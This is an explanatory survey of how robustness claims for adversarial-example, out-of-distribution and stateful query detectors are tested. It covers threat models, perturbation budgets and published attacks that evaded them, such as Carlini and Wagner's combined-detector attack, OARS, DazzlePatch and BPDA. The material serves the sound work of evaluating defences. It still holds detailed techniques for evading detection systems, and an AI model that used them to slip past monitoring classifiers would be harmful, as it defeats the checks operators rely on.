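# Threat models and valid attacks in testing the robustness of detectors

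## Detectors, attacks and threat models

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs on inputs designed to make it fail. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and still leave the message readable. About ten years later, others found a similar weakness in deep neural networks for recognising images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can change which object the network identifies. Many defences followed, but most did not last. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attribute much of this to the difficulty of testing a defence properly.

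### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a file, and returns one label from a fixed list. A detector is a classifier that flags or rejects some inputs, such as malware, spam or manipulated images. It usually computes a single score for each input, and its operator picks a threshold above which an input counts as suspect.

Take a malware scanner and ten files. The five harmless files score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70. The five malicious ones score 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The share of malicious files that the scanner flags is its true positive rate, and the share of harmless files that it flags is its false positive rate. Both depend on the threshold:

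| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Plotting the first rate against the second for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, and a perfect detector reaches the top left corner, where it catches every malicious file and raises no false alarms. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked malicious file scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. Here that happens in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the area is 0.88.

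The false positive rate an operator can tolerate depends on how rare the bad inputs are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a type of detector for manipulated images on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs. When it caught 70% of the manipulated images, its false positive rate was 40%. If an attacker had manipulated ten images in ten thousand, such a detector would catch seven of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms.

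A deeper problem is that the curve describes only the inputs somebody happened to collect. Suppose the scanner and the harmless files stay the same, but the malware's author rewrites the five malicious files until they score 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, the scanner now flags one malicious file in five, the same rate at which it flags harmless ones. To catch four malicious files again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to just under 0.25, and the scanner would then also flag two of the five harmless files.

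### Measuring a change to an input

The rewritten files are adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Research on images mostly uses a narrower definition. Given an ordinary input x with true label y, an adversarial example is a nearby input x′ that the model mislabels.

Whether two images are close depends on how the distance between them is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances that most researchers use. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, regardless of how many others change.

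A grey image of three pixels shows how the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances differ. The original pixel values are (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). One attacker changes them to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), so the changes are 0, +0.3 and −0.4. The ℓ0 distance is 2, the ℓ2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4. A second attacker darkens every pixel of the original by 0.1, which gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.8). The ℓ0 distance is then 3, the ℓ2 distance is √0.03, or about 0.17, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1.

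The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the attacker's altered version. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits the second attacker's image and forbids the first's, while an ℓ0 budget of 2 does the opposite. A budget is therefore meaningful only with a stated distance measure and brightness scale. Many papers measure brightness from 0 to 255, where a common ℓ∞ budget is 8, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

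Threat models that limit the size of a change assume that a small enough change leaves an input's true label the same. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge in their 2016 paper that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. For some inputs, distance is irrelevant. An attacker may change a malicious program a great deal, as long as it still does its damage.

### The worst case, and why tests flatter the model

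With a distance D and a budget ε, robustness becomes a quantity that one can write down:

E[ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

In the formula, L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output f(x′) is when the true label is y. The maximum is the largest loss that any change within the budget can cause for one input x, and E averages that maximum over inputs drawn from the data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, one minus this average is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack within the budget.

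A few hundred or a few thousand sampled test inputs are enough to estimate average performance, but not worst-case performance. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows up to 17 settings for each value, so one photograph has up to 10^3780 permitted variants. Nobody can check them all, and checking some at random is nearly useless when failures are rare. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

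An attack searches for the input within the budget that maximizes the loss. Typically it computes which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, moves the result back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. The search may stop before it finds the worst input. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that any attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and so only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Unlike sampling error, which can go in either direction, the error from a weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is.

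Mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on robustness, complementing the upper bound that attacks provide. Carlini and colleagues note that the available proofs generally cover a specific set of inputs and do not guarantee robustness on new ones.

A tester can also look for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the worst error within a fixed budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers, most of them defended, and plotted accuracy against the budget. The ranking of two defences could change as the budget grew, so a comparison at a single budget ε may reflect the choice of ε more than the defences.

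### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

The budget is one assumption in a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge under which a defence is claimed to hold.

An attacker may aim for any error (an untargeted attack) or for one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The operator of a malware scanner worries far more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious. Biggio and Roli also distinguish evading a system from making it unusable for everyone else. An attacker might make a detector unusable by causing a flood of false alarms.

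An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can change and by how much. A poisoning attack alters the training data, while an evasion attack alters only the inputs to a finished model. Most claims about robust detectors concern evasion attacks. The limit on an evasion attack can be a budget ε or a condition, such as requiring that a program keep its function. Capabilities also include whether the attacker can set the model's inputs directly. Anyone can edit the pixels of an image file, but a spammer writes an email, which the filter's own software then turns into numbers.

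Threat models usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box or black-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may still be able to submit queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. According to the report, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to get an input past a classifier. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial inputs, and try those inputs on the real target. They often work there too, a property known as transferability.

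Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper defines three levels of knowledge an attacker may have about a detector that protects a classifier. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector and designs inputs to fool only the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters or the exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge also knows the parameters and can search for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector.

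The terminology is not quite settled. Biggio and Roli call the black-box attacker who sends queries "zero-knowledge", but object that such an attacker always knows something. Adding code that never runs will not fool a scanner that monitors a program's behavior as it runs, so the attacker must at least know what kind of evidence the scanner uses.

If a zero-knowledge attack succeeds, better-informed attackers can copy it. If the best possible perfect-knowledge attack fails, a limited-knowledge attack must fail as well. This second inference holds only for the best possible attack, because a real white-box attack sometimes does worse than a black-box one. That happens when a defence leaves the model without useful gradients for the attack to follow, and Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence that the test has gone wrong. They give a defence almost no credit for surviving a zero-knowledge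 attack. Carlini and Wagner had included that level only to show that some detectors failed even there. In the 2019 paper, they regret not having said so and ask that nobody cite them in support of zero-knowledge evaluation.

### What a defender may keep secret

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. This rule grew out of an 1883 requirement by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning, even where the attacker has only black-box access to the model. Under this principle, a defender should not rely on real attackers being unaware of how the detector works.

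The principle allows for a secret key, and they give two conditions that a legitimate secret should meet. The defender must be able to replace it quickly if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must be unable to extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, as long as the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output the model should give from the output it does give.

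An operator can quickly replace a detector's threshold, but an attacker who can compute the scores and learn whether each input was flagged can find the threshold by binary search. Ten well-chosen queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range.

### Which successes count, and which failures

Without a threat model, no experiment can settle whether a detector is robust. Carlini and colleagues observe that claims of robustness made without one tend to be either unfalsifiable or trivially false. They are trivially false if every attack counts, since an attacker with no limits can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, or tamper with the model itself. They are unfalsifiable if the defender can declare each successful attack out of scope after the fact.

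Stating the limits beforehand constrains both the defender and the attacker. Suppose a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, and an attacker defeats it with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1. Carlini and colleagues call such a result important and useful, since it suggests that the defence may be of limited use in practice, but they do not count it as a break. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, changing every brightness value by 0.1 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, more than three times the claimed limit. Dong and colleagues deliberately tested defences outside their intended limits and said that they did not mean to contradict the earlier results. Their findings partly favoured the defenders, because models trained on adversarial examples kept some of their robustness against kinds of change that their training had not covered.

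Defenders can satisfy the rule by claiming very little, so a detector can withstand every valid attack even though its threat model describes no real attacker. Vassilev and colleagues recount work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing minimal perturbations. Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a starting point because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

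A successful attack counts against a robustness claim only if the attack stays within the stated limits and the altered input keeps the true label, or the function, that the claim assumes. For example, if a permitted change really turns an image of a cat into an image of a dog, a model that labels it "dog" is correct.

Whether a failed attack supports a claim of robustness depends on how hard the attacker tried. Uesato and colleagues attacked published defences with a method that estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs at pairs of nearby points, so a defence gains nothing by spoiling the slopes inside the network. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks in its original evaluation, but it kept less than 10% under the new one. Another image-cleaning defence fell from 75% to zero on ImageNet, a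 collection of larger photographs. In both cases, the original attacks had failed because they were too weak.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, held up much better in the same comparison. The earlier evaluation had given it 47%, and Uesato and colleagues could report only that the true figure was below that. Their failure to bring the figure down is better evidence of robustness than the original test, because the same method had just broken other defences in the comparison. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still listed adversarial training among the three main classes of defence that had proved resilient.

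## Ten detectors of adversarial images, re-tested in 2017

By 2017 most attempts to make neural networks label adversarial images correctly had failed, and several groups had started trying to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors described in the first seven papers to take this approach, and all ten failed against an attacker who targeted them. The developers of seven of the detectors had released no code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those from the published descriptions. They tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. MNIST is much easier to classify, and their undefended network labelled 99.4% of its digits correctly, compared with 91.5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

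### What the detectors looked for

Three of the detectors use a neural network trained to recognise adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for them, Gong and colleagues trained a separate network, and Metzen and colleagues attached a network to the classifier's inner layers.

Another three detectors use principal component analysis. This method expresses each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much of the variation in the training images they account for. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last components. Bhagoji and colleagues gave the classifier only the first few, so that an attacker could not use the rest. Li and Li applied the same analysis to values inside the network.

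Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compares a batch of images with a batch of natural ones. Feinman and colleagues used kernel density estimation to measure how close an image's representation in the last hidden layer lies to those of training images with the same label. Their detector flags an image as suspicious if it is far from all of them.

The remaining two detectors check whether an image's label changes when the network or the image is altered. Feinman and colleagues ran the network repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random parts of it, and flagged images whose outputs varied too much. Li and Li blurred each image before classifying it, replacing every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it.

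### Treating "detected" as one more class

Carlini and Wagner's attack starts from an image x and a wrong label t, and searches for the image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared ℓ2 distance between the two images. Z stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The loss ℓ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others. If the attacker wants a 3 to be classified as an 8, and the logits are 7 for "3" and 4 for "8", then ℓ is 3. With κ = 0, ℓ falls to zero once "8" has the highest logit and goes no lower, so the search can then concentrate on bringing x′ closer to x. A larger κ pushes the search toward images that the network misclassifies more confidently.

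The attack uses binary search to choose the constant c, which balances the two terms. The image hardly changes and keeps its label if c is too small, while distance has almost no influence on the optimization if c is too large. No value of c works well when ℓ varies by several orders of magnitude during the optimization, so the attack uses logits rather than probabilities.

A detector adds a second condition, since x′ must now fool the classifier and also pass as natural. For a classifier with N classes and a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined the two into one function G with N + 1 classes:

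- G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes
- G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z_F(x)ⱼ for the class "detected"

Z_F is the classifier's vector of logits, and Z_D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 5. If Z_D is 0.4, the "detected" class scores 1.4 × 5 = 7 and wins. If Z_D is −0.4, it scores 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the ordinary label wins. The attacker can therefore run the original attack on G as if it were a single network. Any image for which G returns the target label has fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

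Carlini and Wagner used the plain attack to represent an attacker who is unaware of the detector, and an attack designed for the specific detector to represent one with full knowledge. To represent an attacker with limited knowledge, they typically attacked a substitute trained on separate data.

### The results

The table shows the results for the unaware attacker and the fully informed attacker. Distortion is the average ℓ2 distance between the original images and the adversarial ones. Fooling an undefended MNIST network requires a distortion of 2.05.

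| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distortion 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distortion 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Succeeds; distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Last components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST |
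| First components only (Bhagoji) | No separate test | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of inner layers (Li and Li) | Catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Batch test (Grosse) | Misses batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST; distortion 3.81 |
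| Dropout (Feinman) | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distortion 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blur (Li and Li) | Undoes 80% of the least confident attacks | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their developers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

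Much of the gap between the published figures and the new ones came from weak attacks. Metzen's detector caught 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step, or with another early attack. It caught 81% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, while falsely flagging more than a quarter of natural images. Li and Li had reported catching 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. In the re-test, their full system, which rejects an image if it fails any one of a series of checks, rejected 92% of natural MNIST images and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 images.

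Grosse's extra class caught the strong attack as long as the attacker ignored it. Once the attacker included the extra class in the search, the detector caught nothing, and the attack needed only 10% more distortion. Keeping the trained network secret did not help either. An attacker with a substitute trained on half the data succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended network, with 4% more distortion. Detectors built from neural networks were the least effective kind. Carlini and Wagner thought this unsurprising, since an image that can fool one network can presumably fool two. A later proof ties the difficulty of detection to that of classification.

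Nobody had set a limit on distortion for these attacks in advance, so whether a success counts depends on how the images look. There is little to dispute on CIFAR-10, where Metzen's detector raised the required distortion by a third, but from such a low level that the adversarial images still looked identical to the originals. On MNIST, people begin to notice tampering at a distortion of about 3.81. A defender could argue that such an attack is out of bounds, although a person can notice the tampering and still read the same digit. That argument would not help defend kernel density on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical of their class than the originals had.

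### A signal in the border pixels

Carlini and Wagner confirmed Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation on MNIST. The adversarial digits had far more weight on the last components than natural digits did, enough to detect an attacker unaware of the detector.

Carlini and Wagner then traced the difference to a quirk of MNIST. Its makers had centred each digit on a larger blank square, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components describe mostly those pixels, and together they account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack changes pixels everywhere, including the border, and even a faint grey there is enough for the detector to catch it. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by changing only the earlier components.

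Bhagoji's results were misleading in a similar way. Keeping only 25 components made a simple, fully connected network almost three times as hard to attack as keeping all 784, but that network was still easier to attack than almost any undefended convolutional network, and less accurate. When Carlini and Wagner compared convolutional networks with and without the defence, discarding components brought no gain.

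### An attack that failed for the wrong reason

The dropout detector measures how much the network's output varies from run to run. It takes the average squared length of the output vectors and subtracts the squared length of their average. If two runs on a two-class problem give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both give (1, 0), the result is 0. The detector flags any input whose result is above a threshold such as 0.02.

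Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector with a version of G in which this uncertainty replaced the detector's logit. The detector still caught 60% of the images, a figure that a less persistent tester might have reported as robustness. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss. The uncertainty is computed from probabilities, whose scale varies too much for any constant c to suit the whole search. The attack had failed mainly because the detector made its gradients useless, a problem that researchers soon came to call obfuscated gradients.

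They therefore dropped G. Instead they drew fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and minimized the sum of the ordinary losses over the copies. An image that every copy labels as the target will probably get that label from any new random copy, so its uncertainty is low. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

It also needed more distortion than most. On CIFAR-10 the figure rose about fivefold, to 1.1, although the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and randomization the most promising direction for future work. (They also call its 3.68 on MNIST the largest distortion in the study, but their own figure for kernel density is higher.)

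### Two goals and one budget

Later developers knew they had to test against informed attackers, and many did so by minimizing the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often makes a detector look better than it is.

Suppose the detector flags scores above 0, and the current image scores −3 but is still classified correctly. With λ = 1, a step that lowers the detector's score by 2 and raises the classifier's loss by 1 improves the sum, but it moves the image further from being misclassified, the one goal not yet met. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its limited budget on a condition that the image already satisfies. A different λ might avoid it, but the right value is unknown beforehand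 and can change during the search.

Their first remedy is to attack the classifier until it gives the target label, and to attack the detector only while the classifier keeps giving that label. The second is meant to keep steps against one from undoing progress against the other. For example, if the best step against the classifier is (1, 1) and the detector's score depends only on the second coordinate, the attacker takes (1, 0), which still makes progress against the classifier and leaves the detector's score roughly unchanged.

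They tried the second method on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the first on all but the steganalysis detector, which was slow to run. The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the network so that it can recognise attacks that exploit them. Dense layer analysis trains a second classifier on the activations of inner layers. The sensitivity detector compares the predictions of two networks, one of which is given a transformed image, and the steganalysis detector uses differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded. In the new tests, the threshold was set for 5% false positives.

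| Detector | Developers' own test | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

The developers of the first two confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their detectors. The steganalysis result is slightly weaker evidence, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original final stage with a small neural network that was easier for an attack to optimize against. One natural defense is to train the detector on such attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this. The attacker chooses the image that most misleads the detector, and the defender adjusts the detector in response.

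### Detectors that judge a whole batch

Gao and colleagues later strengthened the batch test that failed in 2017 by comparing the images' representations inside a neural network instead of their pixels. They reported that their detector, SAMMD, withstood an adaptive attack. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* that SAMMD caught standard attacks every time once it had 30 to 50 adversarial images.

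They then added the statistical distance between adversarial and natural images to the attack's loss and optimized 250 images together. An attack on only the fifth layer of the network cut detection there to 3%, but a test at the fourteenth layer still detected every batch. When the loss covered all layers, 97% of the images fooled the classifier and SAMMD flagged only 6% of batches of 300, close to its false positive rate.

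The same images, without any adjustment, reduced Feinman's kernel density detector to chance. Catching 95% of them meant also flagging 95% of natural images.

Batch detectors can still detect some attacks. SAMMD caught 78% of batches when given 2,000 adversarial images, half of them for tuning, but few defenders could expect to collect so many. Having only partial knowledge also hurt the attacker more than it had in 2017. With a substitute network, the attack succeeded 46% of the time, and the best single-layer test caught 84% of batches of 100.

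### Attacking the classifier when the claim is about the detector

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those a network was trained on, such as a picture of a flower sent to a classifier of vehicles and animals. Developers usually design these detectors for inputs that arrive by accident, but some have also claimed robustness to attack. An attacker can try to alter the flower picture so that the detector accepts it, or alter a picture of an ordinary car so that the detector flags it.

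Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that earlier tests of such claims had often attacked the wrong target. The developers of one defence, OSAD, had attacked the classifier and then checked whether the detector still worked. The area under OSAD's ROC curve was 0.81 under that attack, but 0.54, barely better than guessing, under an attack on the detector itself. Classification accuracy was 78% under the attack on the detector and 42% under the attack on the classifier.

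Other tests allowed only tiny changes to the images. A defence called ALOE was originally tested on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained it for changes of up to 8/255 and attacked it at that level. The area under the ROC curve for its simplest version fell from 0.84 to 0.29. This does not refute the original claim, which was made for 1/255, but that claim covered much less than the word "robust" suggests.

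The largest drops in score come from tests in which the attacker alters both familiar and unfamiliar images, which makes the detector mistake each group for the other. In these tests, an undefended detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from each class while allowing for the spread of the data, fell from 0.995 to 0.000. An attacker who only wants to get an unfamiliar image past the detector controls only the unfamiliar images. When only those were altered, the same detector scored 0.50 and ALOE 0.54, so the attacks reduced both to guessing but did not reverse their judgments. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector scored 0.86 under this attack and 0.69 when both groups were altered. They attacked it with ten times as many steps as they used on its rivals, which makes the comparison fairer than most that developers run on their own work.

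Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that developers can add to a finished classifier. The attacks again targeted only the classifier, so the attacker was in effect unaware of the detector. All 16 performed inadequately even against this attacker, which is strong evidence against them.

The partial exceptions deserve less weight. On ImageNet, one Mahalanobis detector separated images attacked by a standard iterative method almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9995. Against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, it scored 0.49. The iterative attack was not designed to evade the detector, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already reduced the score of a detector of the same type to zero on another network. Lorenz and colleagues put adaptive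 attacks last in a four-level testing plan and doubt that resisting them should be the ultimate goal for such detectors. That position is defensible for a detector meant to catch accidents, as long as it is not then described as robust to adversaries.

### When the attack is a sequence of queries

Most of a black-box attacker's queries are slight variations on one image. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed looking for that pattern instead of judging each image alone. Their detector stores each account's recent queries and measures the distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours among them. If the distance is too small, the operator cancels the account. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the training images, sent in random order, would trigger the detector.

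Chen and colleagues' threat model allows unlimited queries and measures the difficulty of an attack by how many of the attacker's accounts are cancelled. It leaves out attacks prepared offline on a substitute model, which such a detector cannot catch. The detector withstood the researchers' own attacks, which transformed each query, for instance by rotating or shifting the image, so that it no longer resembled the others but still got a useful answer.

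That adaptive attack was too weak. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stronger one, OARS, in which the attacker learns about the detector from every rejection. The attacker first uses rejections to learn how different two queries must be to pass. Then the attacker draws new queries with that much variation, discards the ones the detector rejects, and continues the search with the rest. OARS raised the success rate of existing attacks from near 0% to near 100% against four detectors, including the 2019 detector.

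These tests raise the question of whether the distance limit applies to every query or only to the final image. Feng and colleagues define an adversarial example by the distance between the final image and the original, and place no such limit on the queries. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, say explicitly that the limit applies only to the final example. This seems right, because the limit is there to ensure that the image that does the damage keeps its true label, and a query sent only to gather information doesn't need to keep it. Queries do use up the attacker's time, money and accounts, so a claim about this kind of detector should also state a limit on those.

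DazzlePatch, an attack by Ali and colleagues, cuts out the centre of the target image and pastes it into a different photograph for every query, so that the queries look unrelated. It optimizes only the centre, then puts the original border back, and the finished image falls within the budget. They tried it on AdvQDet, a newer detector that catches OARS within three queries and against which OARS was reported to have a 0% success rate. With ε = 0.05, the budget in AdvQDet's original evaluation, DazzlePatch succeeded on 21% of 200 images in one run and on 39% after nine restarts. It reached 75.5% only after 21 restarts and with ε raised to 0.09, so the 39% is the relevant figure for the original claim. Even the 39% assumes that the operator clears the stored queries from time to time, which memory limits may well require.

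The same distinction matters for GWAD, another detector whose developers had reported that it withstood OARS. An off-the-shelf attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 beat it 99.8% of the time, but only 14.9% of the images met the developers' ℓ2 limit. With the ℓ∞ budget cut to 0.01, the attack succeeded 63.8% of the time. This second result is stronger evidence against GWAD because nearly all of those images met the ℓ2 limit.

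A defender can always catch more attacks by treating looser resemblances as suspicious, but this also raises more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate from this trade-off. AdvQDet's developers had not reported false positives between different classes. When Ali and colleagues measured them on German traffic signs, one setting flagged 91% of the 30 km/h speed-limit signs, and a stricter definition of similarity still flagged 32%.

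*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that always evaded Blacklight, one of the four detectors OARS had beaten. Blacklight caught rival attacks 95% to 100% of the time. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) propose a detector that makes two checks. It first looks for queries that share a similar patch anywhere in the image, which might expose a trick like DazzlePatch's. It then tests whether the classifier's outputs depend on one another over time. The outputs should be dependent in an attack, because each query builds on earlier answers, but not in harmless security camera footage, even if the frames look alike.

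Lee and colleagues report catching every attack sequence with at most 6% false positives, and say the detector withstands OARS. Their limit, too, applies only to the final image, and they let the attacker hide among harmless queries and spread the attack over several accounts. But OARS dates from 2023 and targets only the similarity check. An attacker who knew about the second check would also try to break up the correlation over time, and the detector's resistance to OARS is little evidence that such an attack would fail.

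## Thirteen published defences and the design of adaptive attacks

By 2018, developers of defences routinely tested them with strong iterative attacks, and several reported that the attacks had failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust only because their design left an attacker without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within each defence's own threat model.

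### Projected gradient descent and how it fails

The standard iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, giving how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step of PGD is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, and Proj moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the budget's edge. Suppose three pixels have the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), ε is 0.03 and α is 0.02. If the slopes are (4, −0.1, 0.5), the first step gives (0.22, 0.48, 0.92). If the signs stay the same, the second step gives (0.24, 0.46, 0.94), which the projection moves back to (0.23, 0.47, 0.93). Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and take tens to thousands of steps.

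PGD works only if the gradient at the current image is a good guide to where the loss is higher. When it isn't, adversarial images still exist but PGD doesn't find them. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the design of the defence makes unavoidable.

They describe three ways this happens. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a jump or a rounding step. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.71 turns the next 0 into a 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, so the slope an attacker measures in one run can be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients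 come from long chains of computation, in which the slopes shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

### Two remedies

The remedy for shattered gradients is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but replaces the part that shatters the gradients with a smooth approximation when computing them. Many defences clean up an image x with some function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. Since g(x) is meant to be close to x, the attacker can treat g as if it changed nothing and use the gradient of f at g(x). If g rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, a pixel of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and the attacker uses the gradient of f at 0.4 to decide how to change the 0.43. This makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

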